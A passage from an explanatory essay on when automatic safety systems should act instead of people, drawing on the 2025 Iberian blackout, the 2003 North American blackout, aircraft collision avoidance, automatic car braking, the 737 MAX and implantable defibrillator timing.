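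Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without delivering any energy. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*). A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one produces it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

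The disturbance began with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal, with power swinging about once every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, power swung between Iberia and eastern Europe about once every five seconds.

Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure. They reconnected transmission lines (ten of them at 400 kV, according to Bialek), reduced exports to France, and switched a direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. The oscillations died away, but the first two measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power, and lower exports reduced the load on other lines. To reduce exports, operators cut the output of solar plants in the south, which then absorbed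 less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV. Operators had about ten minutes after the second oscillation to make the grid safer, but little sign that it was in danger. According to pv magazine, they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed from generators and what it was getting.

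EPRI argues that there were warnings much earlier. At around 10:30, a large customer's protection disconnected it from the grid because of high voltage. Operators could have responded by starting hydroelectric units, which come online quickly and control voltage well. Instead they relied on switching equipment by hand, taking more than 100 actions that affected voltage that morning. Control-room software typically takes 5 or 10 minutes to reassess the grid's security, so its latest results may be out of date after several quick actions. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in drawing attention to the operator's mistakes, paid for EPRI's review, and EPRI wrote it before it had the panel's final report. Even so, the operators had nearly two hours to start hydroelectric units, which takes minutes.

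### Eighty-four seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the panel's findings on what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and small ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
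| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France shuts down and the grid collapses |

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation in 78 seconds.

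Each loss of generation helped cause the next. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction in output reduced absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The generation near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars when it disconnected. The lost absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later.

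The panel found that load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but its designers had planned for a shortage of power. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, and supplying customers keeps current flowing through the lines, both of which hold the voltage down. Disconnecting customers therefore raised the voltage further, according to Bialek, and more generators tripped. No one had time to stop the load shedding. Heavier rotors would not have saved the grid either, because Iberia still lost synchronism when the panel simulated the event with more inertia.

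High voltage blacked out Spain on 28 April 2025. The voltage stayed more than 10% above its nominal level for just 16 seconds. According to the extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so Spain officially had no voltage violation that day.

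### Reactors that operators had to switch by hand

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The other 42% could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect it manually and did not have time.

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first big disconnection. In that time, they would have had to notice the rise, realize it was worse than the morning's other fluctuations, choose reactors in the right places and switch on several of them. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that adjusts reactive power continuously and automatically could have limited the voltage.

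Physics determined how fast the voltage rose, but the reactors could have been switched automatically instead of by hand. EPRI reports that the French grid operator switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyze such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

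Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), objected that reactors are static devices and can't replace the continuous control that power stations are supposed to provide. Red Eléctrica has a stake in the dispute, since Spain's regulator opened proceedings against it and several power companies in April 2026. But its technical point is sound, because a reactor is either on or off, and switching on too many could make the voltage too low. The panel also found that several large conventional power stations had often failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2026) cites simulations in the final report in which the blackout does not happen if those stations absorb more.

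The dispute is mostly about who should have absorbed the reactive power. Automatic reactors would probably have helped if they had switched on in the first half minute, before any large plant disconnected. From 12:33:16, plants disconnected within about a second of one another, and even an automatic reactor might have been too late.

Spain has since begun to let renewable plants respond to voltage. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that 15 GW of a possible 32.5 GW of capacity could do so by late October 2026. Red Eléctrica also proposed spending another €607 million to control voltage and oscillations. Monforte (2026) reports in *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas* that the regulator responded by criticizing Red Eléctrica for not carrying out investments it had already planned.

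### Relays that tripped too early

Besides the reactors being too slow, some of the overvoltage relays that protect generators' equipment tripped too fast. The panel found that some owners had set theirs to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and that some relays tripped instantly, without a delay to allow the voltage to come back down. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections.

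When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kV. The relay may still have worked correctly. EPRI points out that the voltage on the 400 kV grid rose in some places by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, probably too fast for transformers to adjust. The voltage on their other side, where many of the plants connect, could then be too high while the transmission voltage was still within limits. Bialek says the causes of many of the smaller disconnections remain unknown because nobody was monitoring those generators closely enough.

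Spain's rules also left very little room for error. They let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids below 420 kV.

In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) calculated how long overvoltage relays need to wait for other equipment to bring the voltage down. They used models of four grids, one of which reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. In the models, the fastest devices start to absorb reactive power after 20 milliseconds, renewable plants after 100 milliseconds, and manually switched reactors after 30 seconds.

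If the relays waited 20 milliseconds or less before tripping, each grid had 6 to 15 combinations of plant and event in which no control could act in time. If they waited 160 milliseconds, the available controls could prevent every trip. In one simulation, a sudden loss of demand pushed one plant over its voltage limit. Without any correction, that plant tripped, and nine more tripped after it. When plants absorbed an extra 48 megavars, the voltage came back down 28 milliseconds before the relay would have tripped, and no plants tripped.

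Across all 108 events that put a plant at risk, there were 1,363 trips without correction and none with it. But the simulations covered only the first two seconds and assumed that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops back below the trip level. Many real relays reset only after it drops further. Albustami and colleagues found that a 2% difference between the trip and reset levels could matter as much as the length of the delay.

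A relay that clears a short circuit should act as fast as it reliably can, because the fault won't clear itself. An overvoltage relay should wait as long as the equipment can safely withstand the voltage. But a plant's owner has little reason to choose a long delay, because the owner pays for damaged equipment, while an unnecessary trip affects the whole grid.

### The lost hour of August 14, 2003

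The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario also ended in a cascade too fast for people to stop, but it developed much more slowly. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at 2:14 p.m. without the operators realizing it. At 3:05 a major transmission line sagged into a tree and tripped. Two more tripped by 3:42, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 4:06 another important line tripped, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. By 4:13 most of the affected area had lost power.

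The operators therefore had about an hour after the first line tripped. The task force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, although toward the end of the hour it may already have been too late. That is twice as long as nuclear regulators normally allow a crew before relying on it to act. But the time available starts with the first sign operators can use, and because their alarms had failed, the loss of a line at 3:05 didn't alert them. For most of the hour they believed their grid was in good order, even as other companies called to report problems.

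Automatic load shedding did not activate because it responds to frequency, and Ohio's connection to the rest of the eastern grid kept the frequency close to normal. As lines overloaded and the local voltage sagged, load could be cut only if someone ordered it.

A relay then made things worse, as in Spain. The line that tripped at 4:06 was carrying a very heavy current at a low voltage, but it had no short circuit. Its distance relay divided the voltage by the current and got a result low enough to look like a distant fault. The relay, which was providing backup protection for other lines, disconnected a line that the grid badly needed.

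| Event | When people could still act | When only automatic equipment could |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit near a power station | Beforehand, by choosing relay settings | The first 0.27 seconds, in the example above |
| Iberia, 2025 | From about 10:30 until 12:32 | The last 84 seconds |
| North America, 2003 | From 3:05 until shortly before 4:06 | The cascade after 4:06 |

Faster relays would not have helped in the middle column. Working alarms and a display of the missing reactive power might have, if the operators had felt free to act on them. It is hard to order a city's power cut before a blackout has started, and the 2003 task force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. EPRI listened to recordings of control-room calls from the morning of Spain's blackout. The operators knew that the south had too few generators that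 could control voltage, but they said the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest power stations first, was an obstacle to getting more.

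## Collision avoidance in aircraft and cars

A collision-avoidance system, like an overvoltage relay, can do harm by acting too soon, because the pilot or driver may be about to avoid the collision without it. Designers have divided the work of the last few seconds between person and machine in different ways. In airliners, a computer chooses the escape maneuver and the pilot flies it. In F-16 fighters, the computer flies the maneuver if the pilot does not act in time. In cars, a computer applies the brakes.

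### How airliners count down to a collision

Large airliners in US airspace have had to carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the end of 1993. It is a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. From the replies it calculates how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching. According to the FAA's guide to the system, alerts depend mainly on this quantity:

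time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, so when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart, they have 35 seconds before they collide. If one were overtaking the other and closing at 60 knots, the same distance would leave more than nine minutes. Distance alone would therefore be a poor trigger, so TCAS calculates the time left for both distance and altitude, and normally alerts only when both times are short. It also uses fixed distance limits to cover aircraft that drift together very slowly.

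TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, in which a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to maneuver vertically, such as "Climb, climb". TCAS is designed for a pilot who begins this maneuver within five seconds and soon reaches 1,500 feet per minute. The last two columns below show how much height an aircraft in level flight would gain before the closest approach, based on those figures.

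| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Height gained, 5 s response | Height gained, 10 s response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 20 s | None | – | – |
| 1,000 to 2,350 | 25 s | 15 s | 211 ft | 86 ft |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 336 ft | 211 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 461 ft | 336 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 586 ft | 461 ft |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 711 ft | 586 ft |

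Each second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet. A trained pilot can realistically respond within five seconds, because the traffic advisory usually gives 10 to 15 seconds' notice and the pilot doesn't have to diagnose anything before following the order. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses its order, the pilot is expected to respond within 2.5 seconds.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers also have to choose opposite directions, which two crews could hardly agree on by radio in 15 seconds. The computers exchange messages once a second, and as soon as one chooses to climb, the other can only choose to descend. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

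### Why the pilot still flies the maneuver

The pilot has enough time to act, and can sometimes see hazards that TCAS misses. TCAS doesn't detect aircraft without a working transponder, and its orders, called resolution advisories, can conflict with the need to clear a mountain. The FAA therefore tells pilots to obey a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it.

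Pilots have not always followed collision avoidance advisories. They ignored most of the early ones that told a descending aircraft to climb or a climbing aircraft to descend, so designers made the system issue them less often. Another advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The latest version of the system says "Level off, level off" instead.

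FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near collisions by more than 90 percent, even counting the few it would cause. That estimate depends on pilots responding to its instructions as the designers assumed. Airbus has since built autopilots that can fly the avoidance maneuver, so leaving it to the pilot is a design choice.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a Swiss controller noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision avoidance system on both planes, issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

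The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he could not see the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either plan had enough time to work. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have moved apart, and if the Russian jet alone had descended, it would probably have passed below the other. But nobody had time to find out that the two plans conflicted, and the Russian crew's instructions were ambiguous about which had priority. The rules now clearly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory when a controller disagrees with it. Controllers who know that a crew is responding to an advisory must not contradict it.

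TCAS could already reverse an order when the situation changed, but its logic failed when one pilot disobeyed, so that two aircraft close in height were both climbing or both descending. The next version corrected this.

### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, in what the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. Its final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), makes it possible to reconstruct the time available:

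| Time before the collision | What happened, or could have happened |
|---|---|
| Nearly 2 minutes | The helicopter's instructor pilot says he sees the jet and asks to keep clear of it by eye. The controller agrees |
| 48 s | An app on the helicopter crew's tablets could have sounded an alert, but their helmets couldn't receive it |
| 28 s | A newer collision-avoidance system would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory |
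| 20 s | TCAS gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory. The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone on board presses the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocks those words |
| 1 s | The jet's crew sees the helicopter |

The jet's crew never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS doesn't issue them below 900 feet during a descent. An NTSB (2026) presentation explains that FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, also prohibited pilots from maneuvering on a traffic advisory alone. The crew had 20 seconds to find a dark helicopter against city lights while flying a demanding approach.

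Designers had blocked advisories below a certain altitude to limit nuisance alerts. In early versions of the system, airplanes waiting on the ground to take off could trigger an order to a pilot who was about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can filter out many of these alerts, but nobody lowered the altitude cutoff.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes simulations in which investigators replaced TCAS with its successor, ACAS Xa, and lowered the cutoff, the altitude below which the system stops giving avoidance orders, to 300 feet. These changes reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, but the jet would have needed the order while it was still well above 300 feet, since an airliner on a normal approach descends roughly 11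 feet a second, or 170 feet in 15 seconds.

ACAS Xa combines transponder replies with the GPS positions that other aircraft broadcast, and weighs the probabilities of different future paths. FAA studies found that it improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. Its standards date from 2018, but the NTSB found no ACAS Xa systems in service. It has the same altitude cutoff as TCAS, so installing it without changing that cutoff would have given the jet a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but no order to climb.

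The NTSB recommended that the FAA study a lower cutoff and adopt one if it proves safe. Caution is reasonable because an airplane near the ground has little room to descend and its crew is busy. Tower controllers already get too many alerts. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of their conflict alerts are nuisances, and on the night of the accident an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in half an hour. When the alert for the two aircraft sounded, he took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was talking to another helicopter.

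The NTSB found that the limits of the warning systems were only a contributing factor. It put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route so close to a runway approach that a helicopter at the maximum permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane. From 2018 to early 2025, helicopters on that route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times. The FAA had years to move the route but closed that stretch only after the accident.

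### A fighter that pulls up by itself

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A fighter pilot can be unconscious, or too distracted or disoriented to obey an order to climb, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the escape maneuver itself.

The computer uses the aircraft's position and motion and a stored map of the terrain to continually calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). It carries out this maneuver only when the path is about to stop clearing the ground by a safe margin.

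For an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, the height it needs is roughly:

height = v × sin γ × t + (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ)

The first term is the height lost in the time t that the aircraft takes to roll upright. The second is the height lost while its path curves back to level. Here a is the upward acceleration left after subtracting gravity, about 39 meters per second squared in a 5 g pull. At 250 meters per second in a 45-degree dive, with one second to roll, the aircraft needs 644 meters of height, or about 2,100 feet, plus the safety margin.

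In one of two incidents in Nevada in which F-16 pilots passed out, Popular Science reports that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet.

A pilot deliberately diving at that speed and angle has two seconds left at 1,000 meters to pull up before the computer does. If the computer acted three seconds earlier, it would take over at nearly 1,200 meters and interrupt dives that the pilot could have ended safely. Pilots who regularly fly low would soon want to turn such a system off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, has a design rule that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

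Waiting that long removes most of the need to guess what the pilot intends. Almost no alert pilot would choose to wait past the last safe moment, so a pilot who has not pulled up by then probably needs help. Defence Blog notes that the system also has an override, which gives the pilot a veto. An unconscious pilot can't use the override but doesn't need to, because the system acts unless it is stopped.

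The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. These counts are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, at least for the pilots who were unconscious and would almost certainly have died otherwise. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, or about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. However, this is a forecast, and the laboratory helped develop the system.

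Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding mapped terrain, because another pilot may turn at any moment. The Air Force has developed a similar system to prevent midair collisions and plans to combine it with the terrain system.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars use the same countdown as TCAS. If a stopped car is 30 meters ahead and you are approaching at 15 meters per second, the *time to collision* is two seconds. Radar, a camera or both measure the distance and closing speed, and a computer decides whether to warn the driver or apply the brakes.

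A car that brakes at a deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing this by the speed v gives the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

last moment to brake = v / (2a)

The time needed to swerve a given distance sideways depends on how hard the tires can push the car sideways and, unlike braking time, hardly at all on the car's speed. At a sideways acceleration of 5 meters per second squared, moving two meters takes about 0.9 seconds. The table assumes a stopped car ahead and a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, typical of hard braking on a dry road, and ignores delays in the system.

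| Speed | Last moment to brake | Distance needed | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.6 s | 5 m | 0.9 s |
| 45 mph | 1.3 s | 25 m | 0.9 s |
| 90 mph | 2.5 s | 101 m | 0.9 s |

Drivers in the takeover experiments took 2.72 seconds on average, longer than any of these times, although a driver who is already watching the road can brake much sooner.

At 20 mph, the computer can wait until the driver no longer has time to swerve and still have time to stop the car. At 90 mph, to stop in time, it has to start braking 1.6 seconds before that point, when the driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits until the driver no longer has time to swerve, it can only slow the car to about 72 mph before impact, which still removes more than a third of the car's kinetic energy.

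Emergency braking already works well in ordinary traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, analyzed police-reported crashes and found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often than cars without the equipment. A later study by the same group found 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. People who chose the equipment when it was optional may have been more careful drivers, and such studies can only partly correct for this.

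Needless stops by an automatic braking system can easily outnumber the crashes it prevents. Suppose a driver would hit the car ahead once in 2 million miles, and the system prevents half of these crashes but brakes needlessly once in 100,000 miles (all invented figures). It would then brake needlessly 40 times for each crash it prevented, each time with some risk that the car behind would hit it.

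In May 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, issued a rule that set performance requirements for automatic braking. It covers all new light vehicles and also requires pedestrian braking and collision warnings (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply. Litigation and a regulatory freeze then left them unsure when the rule would apply and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

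On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule. The rule requires the brakes to activate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking, but it struggled at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Perez quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

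NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its risks, and that data should matter more than the test failures alone. A two-year delay may be justified if carmakers can meet the high-speed requirement only by braking for harmless objects. If they merely need better cameras or radar, the delay mostly saves them money while some preventable crashes continue.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this, using the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle was too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

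The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a bad sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a second crash that killed 157.

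When Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and take "immediate action". It therefore classified the hazard as "major", a lower category that required less protection against failure than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

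The pilots reacted quickly to the movement of the nose, but they needed more time to work out that one system was causing it and that they should cut power to the stabilizer's motor. A different Lion Air crew had managed this on the airplane's previous flight. Their captain cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again, then flew on, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

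The Ethiopian crew also appear to have cut power to the stabilizer, but it was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The power was apparently on again about half a minute before the crash. They briefly moved the nose up with the switches, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time.

MCAS had time to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors before acting, so it didn't need to rely on a single reading. A difference of 20 degrees between them would have shown that at least one was wrong. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

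### What waiting demands of the sensors

Predictions improve quickly as the time ahead gets shorter. If a pedestrian unexpectedly speeds up or slows down at 1 meter per second squared, a prediction made three seconds ahead will be wrong by 4.5 meters, enough to turn a collision into a clear miss. A prediction made one second ahead will be wrong by only half a meter. Waiting also gives the pilot or driver more chance to act, so a late activation is less likely to be false.

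However, waiting uses up the time available to correct a mistake. In the F-16 example, the aircraft loses 177 meters of height each second, so if the computer overestimates the aircraft's height by 50 meters, it acts 0.28 seconds late. Designers can add a safety margin for such errors, but the system then acts earlier and interferes more. With a more accurate sensor, the system can wait longer at the same risk.

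Even if a sensor is accurate in normal operation, a fault can make it give the same wrong reading for the whole flight, and only independent information can reveal the error. Waiting would not have corrected the reading on the Lion Air flight, and TCAS has a similar weakness if another aircraft reports the wrong altitude.

But requiring sensors to agree makes a system more likely to miss real dangers. Suppose a car's radar and camera each report a false obstacle in 1 of 1,000 harmless situations and each miss 5% of real ones. If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, false alarms fall to one in a million, but the car misses almost 10% of real obstacles. At night, when the camera misses far more than 5%, the car would often fail to brake for a pedestrian the radar had detected.

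## Medical devices that act without a clinician

Doctors who program an implanted defibrillator, much like engineers who design a car's automatic brakes, choose whether the device acts at the first sign of danger or waits for better evidence. From the early 1980s until the 2000s, doctors mostly chose early action. Then a large trial found that patients did better when their devices waited longer.

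### How a defibrillator decides to shock

In *ventricular fibrillation*, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and blood stops flowing. The person passes out within seconds and, without an electric shock, usually dies within minutes. *Ventricular tachycardia* is a fast but organized rhythm in the same chambers. It can turn into fibrillation or stop by itself.

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) is a battery-powered device that surgeons usually place under the skin of the chest, with a wire leading to the heart. The first patient received one in February 1980, according to Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. It could treat only fibrillation. A modern ICD works in four steps:

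1. It measures the time between heartbeats and counts the short intervals. At 200 beats a minute, 12 intervals take 3.6 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds.
2. It classifies the rhythm. Exercise and disorders of the heart's upper chambers can also cause a fast heartbeat, so the ICD checks whether the rate jumped suddenly, whether the beats are regular, and whether their electrical signal has its normal shape.
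3. It often tries *pacing* first, a burst of weak pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a device that sends eight pulses, spaced at 88% of the time between beats, while it charges for a shock. This can stop 69% of the tachycardias that are slow enough to qualify.
4. If the fast rhythm continues, it finishes charging, which takes several seconds, and delivers the shock.

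Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) recheck the heart rhythm before delivering a shock, but the check can fail. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose ICD started charging after 12 fast beats, or about 3.4 seconds. The fast rhythm stopped during charging, but the device shocked him anyway.

### What a delay costs

In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had no ICD and collapsed with ventricular fibrillation in front of a witness. A first shock within six minutes of the emergency call stopped the fibrillation 93% of the time, compared with 75% for a first shock after more than 16 minutes. The chance of surviving to leave the hospital fell by 6% of its previous value with each additional minute of delay, which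 compounds to a 46% reduction over ten minutes.

The decline would probably be steeper without CPR, which bystanders or first responders had started on 84% of the patients before the ambulance arrived.

An ICD's delays are tiny by comparison. At 250 beats a minute, waiting for 30 beats instead of 12 adds 4.3 seconds. If the Dutch rate also held for such short delays, this would lower the chance of survival by about 0.4%. The wait is worth that small reduction if it prevents many unnecessary treatments.

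### The MADIT-RIT trial

In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients with ICDs to three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients had ICDs because they were at high risk of dangerous rhythms, but they had not yet had a sustained one. The delays below start after the ICD has detected the first several fast beats.

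| Setting | When the ICD treated a fast rhythm | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats a minute: after 2.5 s. 200 or more: after 1 s | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more: after 2.5 s. Slower rhythms: never | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199: after 60 s. 200–249: after 12 s. 250 or more: after 2.5 s | 5% | 4.3% |

*Inappropriate therapy* means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that was not ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. Both new settings reduced it by about three-quarters or more.

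The result for deaths is less certain. It rests on 34 deaths in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group, and the smaller improvement in the delayed group could have been due to chance. It is also unclear why fewer people died. Painful shocks can't be the whole explanation, because most of the unnecessary treatment was pacing and only 4% of the conventional group received an inappropriate shock.

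Appropriate therapy was also less common in the high-rate group, at 9% of patients compared with 22% in the conventional group. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that this is because many slower tachycardias end on their own. It also raises the possibility that pacing does harm, and describes the results as "hypothesis generating". A later analysis by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still described the cause of the lower mortality as incompletely evaluated.

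Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial, according to *AHA*, Stuart's news story about the results. Stuart also quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy".

Later trials supported that advice. In ADVANCE III, which had 1,902 patients, ICDs that required 30 fast beats out of 40 before treating gave 37% fewer treatments than those that required 18 out of 24, with no significant difference in deaths. PROVIDE, with 1,670 patients, found fewer shocks and fewer deaths with longer detection. Pooled results showed about half as many inappropriate shocks and no increase in fainting, which would be expected to rise if the devices were waiting too long.

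Guidelines from 2015 recommend that ICDs wait at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treating a fast rhythm. They also recommend treating only rates above a limit between 185 and 200 beats a minute in patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, describe this cautious programming as the current standard. There is less evidence for people who have already survived a dangerous rhythm, because they made up only about 500 of the roughly 7,000 patients studied.

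Some patients were harmed with the recommended settings. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier et al., 2020) revised the settings for individual manufacturers' devices to make this less likely. But Stiles and colleagues warn against giving such cases too much weight. Doctors record the event in detail when an ICD misses a deadly rhythm, but a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never finds out. Randomized trials measure both outcomes, so Stiles and colleagues rely on them more than on individual cases.

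### A shock the patient can refuse

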